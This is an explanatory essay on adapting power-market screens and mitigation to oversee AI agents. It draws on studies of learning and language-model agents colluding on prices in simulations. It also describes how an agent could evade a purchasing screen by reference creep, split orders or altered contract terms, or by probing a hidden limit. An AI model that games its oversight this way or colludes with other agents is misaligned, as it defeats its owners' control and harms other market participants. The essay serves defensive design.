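Defenders of baseline methods can reply that these failures call for better baselines. One proposal, by Laidlaw and colleagues, compares how often two policies reach each situation instead of how likely they are to take each action. Kwa and colleagues say this version still has the weakness they found if it uses KL divergence. Another option is to limit total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues show that this is worse, because the agent then raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if the reference is the trusted person. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action the reference never takes.

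The paper proposes a more pessimistic imitation, which considers several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three models give switching off the alarm probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0%, the pessimistic imitation uses 0%, so no agent with a finite divergence from it can switch off the alarm. If one of the models is correct, an agent that stays close to the imitation is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person.

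The probabilities may then add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. In theory, these requests become rare over time, but nobody has a practical version for large models. The researchers also accept that any limit of this kind may hold back an agent that could outperform people.

Designers can also limit how hard or how far ahead an agent optimizes. Karwowski and colleagues developed a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall in true reward, although it can give up some improvement. They also found that the fall was less severe for short-sighted agents. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5, which halves the weight of reward at each step, gives a reward ten steps away about 0.1% of its full weight, compared with about 90% for a factor of 0.99.

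A short horizon would discourage an agent from schemes with delayed rewards, such as accepting lower profits now to raise a reference level later. It would not prevent harmful shortcuts with immediate rewards, and it would make the agent worse at long projects. The evidence comes only from small simulated worlds.

A more modest defense is that limits need to work only until people learn to give AI systems better goals. Arbital describes using a limited AI for one step in a larger plan to make later AI safer. Even an imperfect impact measure might help by showing human operators a plan's largest effects, so they can decide whether to allow them.

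This defense requires the limit to work against the agents that people use in the meantime, not against every possible agent, so the theoretical results do not refute it. The separate grader in OWE-Bench met that standard for 14 recent models, but it only had to protect a score, which is much easier than measuring an agent's effects on the world. Arbital warns that the more an impact measure restricts an agent, the more the agent gains by finding a loophole, and that a more capable agent has more places to look for one. If people use limited agents to develop more capable ones, they may have to replace the limits before finding better goals.

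## Learning algorithms as bidders in markets

Researchers have tested market rules by letting software agents bid in simulated auctions. *Agent-Based Simulation of an Automatic Mitigation Procedure* (Entriken and Wan, 2005) tested a procedure that California's grid operator had proposed. The agents chose bids to maximize profit in a market with two locations. The simulations ran with and without mitigation, and varied both demand and how much power could flow between the locations. Mitigation lowered prices when they would otherwise have reached the market's price cap.

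The procedure therefore restrained profit-seeking programs without changing their objective. But a lower price may still be above the competitive level, because an agent that knows the threshold can offer just below it.

The agents also learned to profit from congestion. In the earlier example of a city behind a full line, power costs $30 outside and $90 inside, so the 300 MW crossing the line gains $18,000 in value each hour. If sellers outside the city face little competition, they can raise their offers to almost $90 and take most of that gain. Entriken and Wan found that such bidding can eliminate the price difference between two places.

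### Learning agents under mitigation and price caps

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and comes to prefer those that earn the most reward. Q-learning, a simple version, keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each action in each situation. After each auction, the agent updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (profit + g × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

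Here *a* sets how fast the agent learns, and *g* is the discount factor. If the old estimate is 100, the profit is 80, the best estimate for the next situation is 100, *a* is 0.1 and *g* is 0.5, the new estimate is 103. If *g* were zero, the agent would ignore any effect of today's bid on tomorrow's profit.

Yu, Liu and Price (2010), in *Evaluation of Market Rules Using a Multi-Agent System Method*, gave this algorithm to 23 generators in a model of the western US grid. The model had 225 nodes, real data on plant efficiency, and hourly demand from May to October 2004. As in PJM, mitigation capped offers at 10% above cost for plants needed to relieve uncompetitive lines.

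| Compared with offers at cost | No mitigation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers' total payments | +9.7% | +2% |
| Cost of generation | +1.5% | +0.5% |
| Largest generator's profit | +47.9% | No gain |

This is the most realistic test of a screen against learning bidders described here, and the screen did well. But the agents could not choose markups above 16%, so the experiment does not show what they would have done if higher markups had been available. Q-learning is also much weaker than the AI systems a power company could use today.

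Two of the agents owned 64% of the capacity in their area. In one run, on a day of high demand, they had learned to favor markups of 12% and 8% without mitigation, and 8% and 4% with it. Both markups with mitigation were within the 10% allowance, so the operator would not have changed them. Yu and colleagues call this implicit collusion, since neither agent saw the other's bids. But they also describe both agents as pivotal, and a pivotal seller can raise prices on its own.

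When a plant belonged to a company that had to buy more power than it generated, the agent learned to offer at close to cost, because a high price would have hurt the company. Forward contracts similarly reduce how much a seller gains from high prices.

*Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (Kell, Forshaw and McGough, 2020) tested a cap on all offers instead of a screen. It simulated the British market of 2018, with 60 companies and 1,085 plants, and had one company or group learn how to bid while the rest offered at cost. With a cap of £600 per megawatt-hour, the average price was £70 to £100 when the learner controlled less than about a third of capacity, and £170 to £220 when it controlled more. With a cap of £150, the price stayed between £60 and £80 regardless of how much capacity the learner controlled.

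A single agent controlled each group's plants, so the experiment does not show that companies would learn to collude. The model also left out transmission limits, and the agent's reward was the average market price, a stand-in for profit.

A bidder can also use the screen's thresholds as an input. Rhodes and colleagues wrote the conduct and impact tests into their search as constraints, and found some of the coordinated bids that raised prices on their test networks by doing so.

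### When high prices mean collusion

Tacit collusion is coordination without an agreement. Each seller keeps its price high because it expects rivals to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own. High prices in a simulation can also result from one seller's market power or from agents that learned badly.

Renshaw-Whitman, Zobernig and colleagues studied how learning can fail in toy markets, mostly with two or three sellers (*Non-stationarity in multiagent reinforcement learning in electricity market simulation*, 2024). An agent that trains independently treats its rivals as part of the environment, even though they are also changing their strategies. In the experiments, independent learners settled on bids that were not the best response to each other. Agents whose training took account of everyone's actions came much closer to the best response. In one version of the market, they also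 earned less than the independent learners, so a designer who relied on those learners would have overestimated the danger of market power.

Training can also push results toward competition. Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing long-term electricity market design for ambitious decarbonization targets*, searched extensively for training settings that made independent learners behave competitively in a simplified Italian market. That is reasonable for studying energy policy, but the resulting behavior is not evidence that such learners compete without this tuning.

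Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, tried to separate collusion from ordinary market power. They trained four generators to trade on a seven-node grid in 18 scenarios, each for 100,000 auctions. Demand and costs stayed fixed within each scenario, and the generators could see prices at every location but not each other's offers. The researchers then picked three suspicious scenarios for closer study.

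In each scenario, the researchers forced one agent to maximize its immediate profit. In two scenarios, its rivals responded by lowering their offers, which hurt the deviating agent, and later raised them again. This punishment disappeared when the researchers retrained the agents with little memory and almost no concern for future profit. Undercutting in these two scenarios also raised an agent's profit at first, but generally left it worse off once all the agents had responded. In the third scenario, the agents showed none of these signs of collusion, although prices were still above the competitive level.

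Even in the two collusive scenarios, offers stayed high after the agents lost their memory and patience, because full transmission lines had given them market power that did not depend on coordination. A monitor that saw only the prices could not have distinguished this market power from collusion.

*Combatting Collusion Between Reinforcement Learning Agents in Electricity Markets*, a bachelor's thesis by Zhang (2023), tested remedies in two simulated power markets. Adding an agent that maximized everyone's welfare did not help, and neither did limits on batteries and output. Taxes or a scheme of rewards and punishments worked better.

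### Language models that arrive at high prices

A company can use a large language model in a particular market without training it for that market, by describing the task in a prompt. In the best-known experiment, by Fish and colleagues, two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and kept notes from one period to the next. Nobody told them to collude and they could not communicate, but their prices rose above the competitive level. Garra (2026) describes this experiment and repeats part of it in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*.

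Prices depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. They were highest when the prompt warned against undermining profitability, and lower when it mentioned that undercutting a rival can increase sales. Fish and colleagues also restarted some runs from an earlier point, with an agent's notes replaced by concerns about a price war. Prices rose significantly, which is good evidence that these concerns helped to keep them high.

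Garra found a weaker effect with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The competitive price in this market was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.93. With the first prompt, 16 of 21 runs ended above the competitive price, but only one ended above the monopoly price. With the second prompt, 6 of 21 ended above the competitive price.

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) uses a harsher market, in which two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one makes every sale. It pairs seven standard learning algorithms in every combination. Prices ended up competitive, or near cost, in 25 of the 28 markets, although some pairs needed millions of periods to get there.

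Language models could keep prices high even in this market, depending on how they were connected to it. Models that read the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period sustained high prices against copies of themselves. Models that read a summary of their own profits every 25 periods, and replied with a set of probabilities for different prices, moved toward the competitive price. When models with different setups competed, one sometimes set a high price and the other regularly undercut it, but both prices stayed above cost.

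This suggests that hiding rivals' prices might help, but some agents in Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's power market learned to punish a rival even though no agent ever saw another's offers.

Differences between sellers can also weaken collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which similar language models raised prices 22% above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10% when some models were less patient than others, and to 7% when some had less data. Adding more sellers or mixing in Q-learning agents broke up the collusion, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one made it more stable.

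Using models from different developers is a less reliable remedy. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) put five buyers and five sellers, all language models, through 30 rounds of trading. Mixed groups of sellers did not always collude less than groups that used one model. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk to each other.

All these markets are toys. None has a power grid, a reference level or an operator that can overwrite an offer.

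### Written bans and monitored sanctions

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with rules that a program enforced. Two language models acted as firms that each decided how much of two goods to produce. Such firms can collude by dividing the market, with each producing a different good. The researchers scored market division from 0 to 4 by comparing the firms' specialization and market shares with those expected of independent profit-seeking firms.

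One group of firms had no rule. A second had a prompt that forbade collusion and dividing the market. In the third, a program checked production and market shares against fixed thresholds. It could warn a firm, then fine it 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and finally suspend it. Each group had 90 runs, spread over six pairings of models.

| | No rule | Written ban | Monitored sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
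| Severe collusion (score of 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion (3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban made little difference overall, and firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it (3.60 compared with 2.93). Sanctions lowered the average score for all six pairings. The paper explains that to deter collusion, the expected sanction has to be at least as large as the gain from colluding. The same reasoning applies to penalties for market manipulation.

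The experiment probably overstates how well such rules would work elsewhere. The program monitored nearly the same measures that the researchers used to score collusion, so firms could have improved their scores while coordinating in some other way. Profits did fall, but partly because of the fines. The researchers also chose the penalties after pilot runs in the same kind of market. The program issued 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the firms did not simply obey the rules, and power market operators intervene far less often than the program did.

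Garra's results support the same conclusion. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Charging the agents expected damages brought prices under the first prompt close to that level. Unlike a fixed fine, damages grow with the overcharge. If two sellers overcharge buyers by $1,000, face a 50% chance of detection and would owe double damages, the expected cost is $1,000, which cancels the gain. Adding a third seller that set random prices was the strongest measure.

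The measures that worked changed what the agents could earn, either through penalties or new competition. Neither study tested a screen that replaces a high price with a reference level, so neither shows how well such a screen would work against language models.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes testing agents' behavior before allowing them to make market decisions. It argues that their written reasoning is too unreliable to serve as evidence of collusion. A certifier could force one agent to cut its price and see whether the others punish it, as Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did. Grid operators cannot run this test on live bidders, and an agent that keeps learning might behave differently after it passes.

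### How coordination can escape a screen

A screen that tests sellers one at a time can miss several sellers that have market power only together. Suppose five firms each have 250 MW of capacity that costs $40 per megawatt-hour to run, and the grid needs 900 MW, including reserves. If any one firm withdraws, the other four can still supply 1,000 MW, so no firm is pivotal. If no line is congested, New England's screen sets no limit on their energy offers.

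If only one firm asked $150, it would sell nothing. But if two firms ask $150, the other three can supply only 750 MW, and the price rises to $150 for everyone. Buyers pay an extra $99,000 an hour. If the two firms split the remaining 150 MW, each earns $8,250.

Either firm could earn $16,350 by asking $149 and taking all 150 MW. In a single auction, this temptation would probably break up the arrangement. In repeated auctions, the other firm can respond by returning to $40. The firm that undercut would gain $8,100 in one hour and lose $8,250 in every later hour. A learning agent could discover this by trial and error, without any message from its rival.

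Screening the two firms would not be enough if the margins were wide. With reference levels of $40, both could offer at $140 and still pass New England's general conduct test, so replacing failed offers together would not help. If the high offers continued, reference creep could also raise the limits.

PJM's three-pivotal-supplier test is better suited to this problem. Applied to these five firms, it gives a score of (1,250 − 500 − 250)/900, or 0.56, so all of them would fail. But PJM uses the test to limit offers only when a line is congested. The test also limits honest sellers, because it checks whether a few firms could raise the price together, not whether they are doing so.

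### Automated bidding in real power markets

Power companies increasingly experiment with bidding algorithms that learn, according to Seredyński and Tsaousoglou. Simpler automated bidding is already common in Australia, where it has led bidders to change their offers far more often. A program can update its offers every few minutes from a price forecast without learning how rivals react, so the increase alone is not evidence of the manipulation and collusion that the country's regulator fears.

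Batteries are a natural use for such programs, but coordination would be hardest to recognize there. A company with many batteries can make a high afternoon offer look like a genuine opportunity cost by holding power back in the evening, which raises the evening price. Several companies' programs could learn to do this together, even if none of the companies were large. The operator would find that every price forecast was accurate, but the programs would have made the forecasts accurate by withholding power.

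## Which features carry over to AI agents

Screening in a power market depends on how the market is organized. Giberson argues in *The Kluge That We Need* that grid operators can restrain opportunism because of how their networks work, not because of anything special about electricity. Trades flow continuously through one scheduler and one clearinghouse, and the operator constantly measures the state of the grid. An AI agent with a web browser and a company credit card doesn't pass through a central system like this, so a designer who wants to screen it has to create the conditions that power markets already have.

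### Seven conditions

The table compares a power auction with two kinds of work that an AI agent might do.

| Condition | Power auction | Buying goods | Open-ended work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action has a standard form | Yes | Yes, if the agent can buy only through an order form | No |
| Physical cost or need anchors the benchmark | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Software can compute what would have happened otherwise | Yes | Yes, if suppliers share stock figures | Partly, for code with good tests |
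| A safe replacement action exists | Usually | Usually | Seldom |
| Harm is mostly money, and refunds can repair it | Mostly | Mostly | Often not |
| The monitor knows as much as the agent | Partly | Partly | Often not |
| The law can fine an owner | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone can trace the cause |

A power seller's offer consists of prices, quantities and operating limits, so software can compare it with a benchmark field by field. A company can have its purchasing agent fill in a similar form, but then the agent can't do anything the form leaves out, such as emailing a supplier to ask for faster delivery. *The future of agentic AI*, from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, describes most agents in use as closely supervised and limited to a few steps, such as submitting expense claims. A form can cover that kind of work, but agents can now do much longer tasks, which include many actions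 that don't fit into a form.

A gas plant's reference level can be based on the fuel it burns per megawatt-hour, which the owner cannot change by bidding differently. Purchases of goods have a similar physical basis, since a factory that uses 40 filters a week has no ordinary reason to buy 400. *SolarChain-Eval* (2026) shows why this basis matters. In its simulated energy markets, removing a penalty for breaking physical limits raised the agents' rewards but created severe safety risks. The benchmark can expose, for example, an agent that earns more by backing invalid supply. A sales pitch or a research summary has no such physical basis, so its reference level can only come from what people or the agent did before.

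An operator can clear the market twice because it has every offer and a working model of the grid. The effect of a purchase on a supplier's stock is even easier to calculate. The effect of an email is harder to measure, because software would have to predict what the recipient would have done without it.

Replacing a power offer is fairly safe because the plant can still run and its owner still gets paid. Replacing a purchase order with a smaller one is usually safe too. Replacing one step of a longer plan is riskier, because later steps depend on it. If software swaps one command in a database transfer for a milder one, the result may be worse than either finishing the transfer or never starting it.

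Refunds also make mistakes easier to tolerate. An operator can repay an overcharge, however slowly, and a company can often return surplus goods, but nobody can take back a leaked file. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences*, a workshop report from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls existing safeguards such as artifact verification too brittle for fast actions that are hard to reverse.

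Power markets only partly meet the condition about knowledge, because sellers know their own costs better than the monitor does. Unlike a grid operator, an AI agent's owner can copy the agent and test the copy on invented orders. But a capable agent may understand its task better than anyone who reviews its work. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that relying too heavily on human oversight is impractical and defeats the purpose of using agents. It describes AI monitors as promising but warns that they are open to the same risks as the agents they watch.

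Fines work less directly on AI agents than on power companies. A generating company that pays a fine also makes the decisions the fine is meant to change, but a fine on an AI agent's owner changes the agent's behavior only if the owner then retrains it, restricts it or switches it off.

### A screen for a purchasing agent

Suppose a company lets an AI agent buy replacement parts for its machines. The reference order is the average of the agent's accepted orders over the past 90 days, currently $2,000. The conduct margin is 50%, so any order up to $3,000 passes. A larger order goes to an impact test, which measures how much more of the supplier's stock it would take than the reference order would:

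impact = (order − reference order) / value of the supplier's stock

If the impact is more than 10 percentage points, the software replaces the order with one for $2,000. The test matters because buying all of a small supplier's stock can leave its other customers without parts.

| Order | Supplier's stock | Conduct test | Share of stock, order and reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,800 | $10,000 | Passes | Not tested | Order stands |
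| $4,500 | $100,000 | Fails | 4.5% and 2% | Order stands |
| $4,500 | $10,000 | Fails | 45% and 20% | Software cuts it to $2,000 |

The second order is unusually large but harmless, because it takes only 2.5 percentage points more of a big wholesaler's stock than the reference order would. The same order placed with a small supplier would take 25 points more of that supplier's stock.

The largest order allowed is either $3,000 or the $2,000 reference order plus 10% of the supplier's stock, whichever is higher. For the wholesaler, that is $12,000, six times the reference order. The impact test protects the supplier's other customers, not the company's budget, so the company would still need an ordinary spending cap.

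The replacement can also be a mistake. If two machines have broken down, $2,000 may pay for the parts for only one. The agent therefore needs a way to justify a large order in advance, much as a generating firm can submit its fuel price. The evidence should come from a source the agent cannot edit, such as a fault report from the machine.

### Three ways around the screen

The agent can raise its own reference order by ordering a little more each time, as a power seller can with reference creep. Suppose every order in each 90-day window is 40% above the current reference order, and the company updates the reference order when the window ends.

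| Window | Reference order | Conduct limit | Each order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $3,000 | $2,800 |
| 2 | $2,800 | $4,200 | $3,920 |
| 3 | $3,920 | $5,880 | $5,488 |
| 4 | $5,488 | $8,232 | $7,683 |

After four turns, the agent's orders have grown to $7,683 each, 3.84 times the original reference order. None has failed the conduct test, so the impact test has never run, even though an order of that size would take 77% of the small supplier's stock. The agent may be ordering too much because it is rewarded for never running out of parts, without trying to defeat the screen.

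The company could cap the reference order at 120% of a figure that a manager has approved. With an approved figure of $2,000, the reference order could not rise above $2,400 or the conduct limit above $3,600. The screen would then adapt poorly to real growth. If the company's needs doubled, the software would cut a $4,000 order from the small supplier to $2,400 until a manager approved a new figure. If a manager approved the current reference order at every review, the cap would only slow its rise.

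The agent can also split a large order. Three $1,500 orders on the same afternoon would take 45% of the small supplier's stock, as much as the $4,500 order that the software replaced, but each is below the reference order. The company can fix this by testing the total of all orders to one supplier over seven days. If it normally places one order a week with each supplier, the weekly reference is $2,000, and the three orders together fail both tests.

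However, this repair also restricts legitimate orders. If two departments each needed $1,800 of parts in the same week, they would exceed both limits at the small supplier and have to share $2,000. The agent could still get around the limits by waiting until the seven days had passed or having a second agent place some of the orders.

To add up orders from different agents, the software needs a record of who owns each agent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable digital identity tied to its owner's verified legal identity. However, such identifiers could show outsiders what a company is buying. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which assesses identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, also considers their effects on privacy and the concentration of power.

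A third way around the screen is to change the contract's other terms without changing the price or quantity. Suppose a supplier offers faster delivery if the company agrees to repeat a $2,000 order every week for a year, and the agent accepts. The screen checks a $2,000 order, but the company has committed to spending $104,000. Sellers in PJM have similar freedom when the operator limits their prices but not their plants' minimum run times.

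The company could screen the total commitment, including future purchases and cancellation fees, and let the agent accept only contract forms that the company's lawyers have approved. A person would review any other terms. If the agent placed 400 orders a month and 5% of them had unapproved terms, half-hour reviews would take ten hours a month. The company would also lose some good deals while suppliers waited for an answer.

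Even with all three repairs, the screen would not check whether the company needed the part or whether the supplier was honest. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, draws a related distinction between authorization to spend and authorization to judge.

### Where the design fits

The design suits agents whose actions are narrow, frequent and priced, such as ordering supplies, booking freight or buying advertising. Such an agent may place hundreds of comparable orders in 90 days, so an unusual one stands out. Replacing an order by mistake also does little harm. By contrast, a company that builds one factory a decade has no comparable recent orders to use as a reference.

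Writing code is a harder case. Software could flag any change 50% longer than the agent's average, but one altered line can open a security hole, while deleting 5,000 unused lines may be harmless. Running the company's tests on the program with and without the change is a real impact test, but it covers only the behavior someone thought to test.

In open-ended research, unusual steps are often the valuable ones, so a conduct test would flag discoveries along with mistakes. The harm may also come from what the agent learns, such as how to make a dangerous chemical, and replacing a later action would not undo that.

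Persuasion fits the design worst. An agent could send messages of ordinary length, tone and number and still mislead everyone who read them. An impact test would have to estimate what readers would otherwise have believed, and misled readers may not know they have anything to complain about.

A company can still limit the measurable parts of such work, such as an agent's spending, its computing time and the number of files it deletes. Robinhood, a US brokerage, lets a customer's AI agent trade only in a separate account with money the customer has set aside for it, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). This protects the customer's main portfolio without requiring an estimate of what a sensible trade would be, but it doesn't protect other people from the agent's trades.

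### Ideas borrowed from stock markets

Researchers who want to police AI agents as market participants have borrowed mainly from financial regulation. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closest to proposing a full system. They think general intelligence may first emerge from many specialized agents that trade skills, in which case making each agent safe would not be enough. They propose that the agents trade in a controlled market with limited, monitored connections to the outside world.

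One proposed safeguard is the circuit breaker, which stock exchanges use to pause trading when prices fall sharply. In the agents' market, a sudden rise in transactions or one group's grab for resources would trigger it. The system might first raise the cost of transactions or limit how often certain agents could act. In a severe case, it would pause all nonessential activity until someone had analyzed the problem.

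A circuit breaker, unlike a power market's screen, needs no estimate of what each agent should have done, and it can catch harm that no single agent causes. Suppose 40 companies use similar purchasing agents, and a rumor of a shortage leads each agent to order $2,900 of parts from the same wholesaler, which has $100,000 of stock. Every order passes the conduct test, but together they total $116,000. A breaker that paused sales when an hour's orders exceeded 30% of the stock would stop them after the eleventh order.

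Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has a similar concern about financial markets. In June 2026 she warned that trading agents could cause a "market meltdown" by all reacting the same way to the same signal (The Next Web, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). The Bank is researching "kill switches" for AI (OECD, *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks*, 2026).

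However, badly designed circuit breakers can amplify volatility and depress share prices, according to research Vereckey describes in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. The purchasing agents might have a similar problem, because an agent that expected a pause would have a reason to order before the pause began. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests adding a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, which would give people and other agents more time to respond. A delay would do little harm to an order for spare parts but could make an agent useless for urgent work.

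Tomašev and colleagues also propose small taxes on transactions between agents, to discourage them from flooding the market with requests. They would also charge agents for some of the harm done to others. For example, an agent that added information to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95% of that information was already there. They concede that the value of information depends on the setting and that duplicates are sometimes useful. Such a fee has the same weakness as a reference level, because someone has to estimate the right figure.

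The proposal to hide the details of monitoring from agents, which is meant to prevent gaming, conflicts with practice in power markets, where generating firms know their reference levels and can contest them. Secrecy would stop a purchasing agent from calculating the limit in advance, but the agent might still discover it by testing orders. If the limit stayed fixed and the agent knew it was between $2,000 and $4,000, the agent could find it to within $10 by placing eight orders with a small supplier, halving the range each time. Separate rules for the owner and the agent may work better. The owner would know the margins and be able to appeal, while the agent would see only whether an order went through.

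### Who would run the screen

The purchasing company has good reason to run the conduct test, because it pays for excessive orders. It has less reason to run a strict impact test, which mainly protects the supplier's other customers, so someone else would have to require that test or suppliers would have to impose their own limits. The company's finance department could run the software, provided the agent could not change the software or its records.

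In 2003 the economist Robert Michaels questioned whether power market monitors could be independent at all, according to Giberson's *Market Monitors in Electric Power Markets, II*. This concern also applies to AI agents, since a company that screens its own agent would have an even more obvious conflict of interest.

*The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes four layers of oversight for AI in finance. Software running beside each model would regulate it, and each firm would combine the data from its models and enforce its own policies. Agents run by the regulator would look for collusion and instability across the industry, and independent auditors would check the system. If purchasing agents at 40 companies were emptying the same warehouse, only something like the third layer, the regulator's agents, could detect it.

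*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) also proposes AI overseers, modeled on market surveillance teams. They would track prices, bids and resource use, and could slow agents down, force them to act partly at random or call in a person. The overseers would have no stake in the other agents' rewards, which removes one incentive to overlook abuse. But an overseer could still share the agents' blind spots, especially if a developer built both from the same model.

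These proposals depend on real-time monitoring. A grid operator sees every offer as it arrives, but comparable tools for monitoring AI agents may not exist. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, write that regulators and developers agree on the need for real-time monitoring, but that no mature system can handle the number and complexity of agents now in use. The law is also poorly suited to continuous screening. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that the European Union's AI Act relies largely on reports that companies make before they put a system on the market.

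*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in the US Congress that would add outside oversight. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organizations instead. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a document on the Minnesota House of Representatives' website, describes a version in which the government authorizes expert bodies, and companies choose whether to seek their certification. A White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

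All of these bodies would examine models or companies, not individual actions. They would be more like FERC deciding whether a seller may charge market prices than like an operator screening the seller's offers. They could require a company to have a screen and test whether it works, but the company would still have to run it.

Safety checks also cost money and slow agents down, so careful companies may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that let approved agents charge more. Customers would pay extra only if they trusted the certificate and cared about the risk. And when one company's agent buys up a supplier's stock, the supplier's other customers have no say in which agent that company chose.

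### Who would be liable

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that an AI agent that can move money cannot be held responsible under existing US law. A person or company has to answer for it. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson thinks existing consumer protection law covers companies whose agents cause harm. Ferguson compares an agent to a tool that does what someone told it to do, and he puts great weight on audit trails. Zweifel-Keegan thinks companies will need tamper-proof records of who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. The purchasing screen would produce much of that record automatically.

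Laws that depend on intent are harder to apply to AI agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are poorly suited to them. The main federal law applies only if a person accesses a computer intentionally, and an agent may break into one that nobody told it to enter. A screen avoids the question of intent, as in power markets, but it can only stop an action and cannot compensate people the agent has already harmed.

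UK regulators also look to existing law. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), introduces a joint statement on how current rules apply to personal AI agents. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, a summary of the forum's earlier paper, no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defense. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, a forum member, has separately said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

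Deciding which company should pay can still be hard, because one firm may supply the model, another may build the agent and a third may use it. The forum calls this the "many hands problem". Digital Watch describes dividing duties so that the model's provider helps with monitoring and emergency controls, the builder adapts those tools, and the user oversees the agent at work. Firms that spoke to the DRCF asked for tiers of liability and a clear "issuer of record".

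Suppose the purchasing agent splits its orders and buys all of the small supplier's stock, and a clinic loses $30,000 because it cannot repair its equipment. If the purchasing company has to pay, it has a reason to add the seven-day test. If the agent's developer has to pay, it has a reason to stop the agent from splitting orders for every customer, but the company has less reason to screen its orders. The company can see its own orders and stock, while only the developer can retrain the model, so making just one of them liable would leave some cheap precautions undone.

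In practice, contracts may put the cost on whoever has the least control. For example, Robinhood's disclosures make the customer ultimately responsible for an agent's trades. Proposed laws would move some of the cost to developers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

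Winning a lawsuit is of little use if the agent's owner cannot pay. Tomašev and colleagues would require agents to deposit a bond before taking on high-risk tasks. If an independent AI overseer found malice or negligence, the money would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. In the clinic's case, a $10,000 bond would leave $20,000 unpaid unless the insurance pool or a court award covered the rest. A bond large enough to cover the worst possible harm would keep small companies from using such agents.
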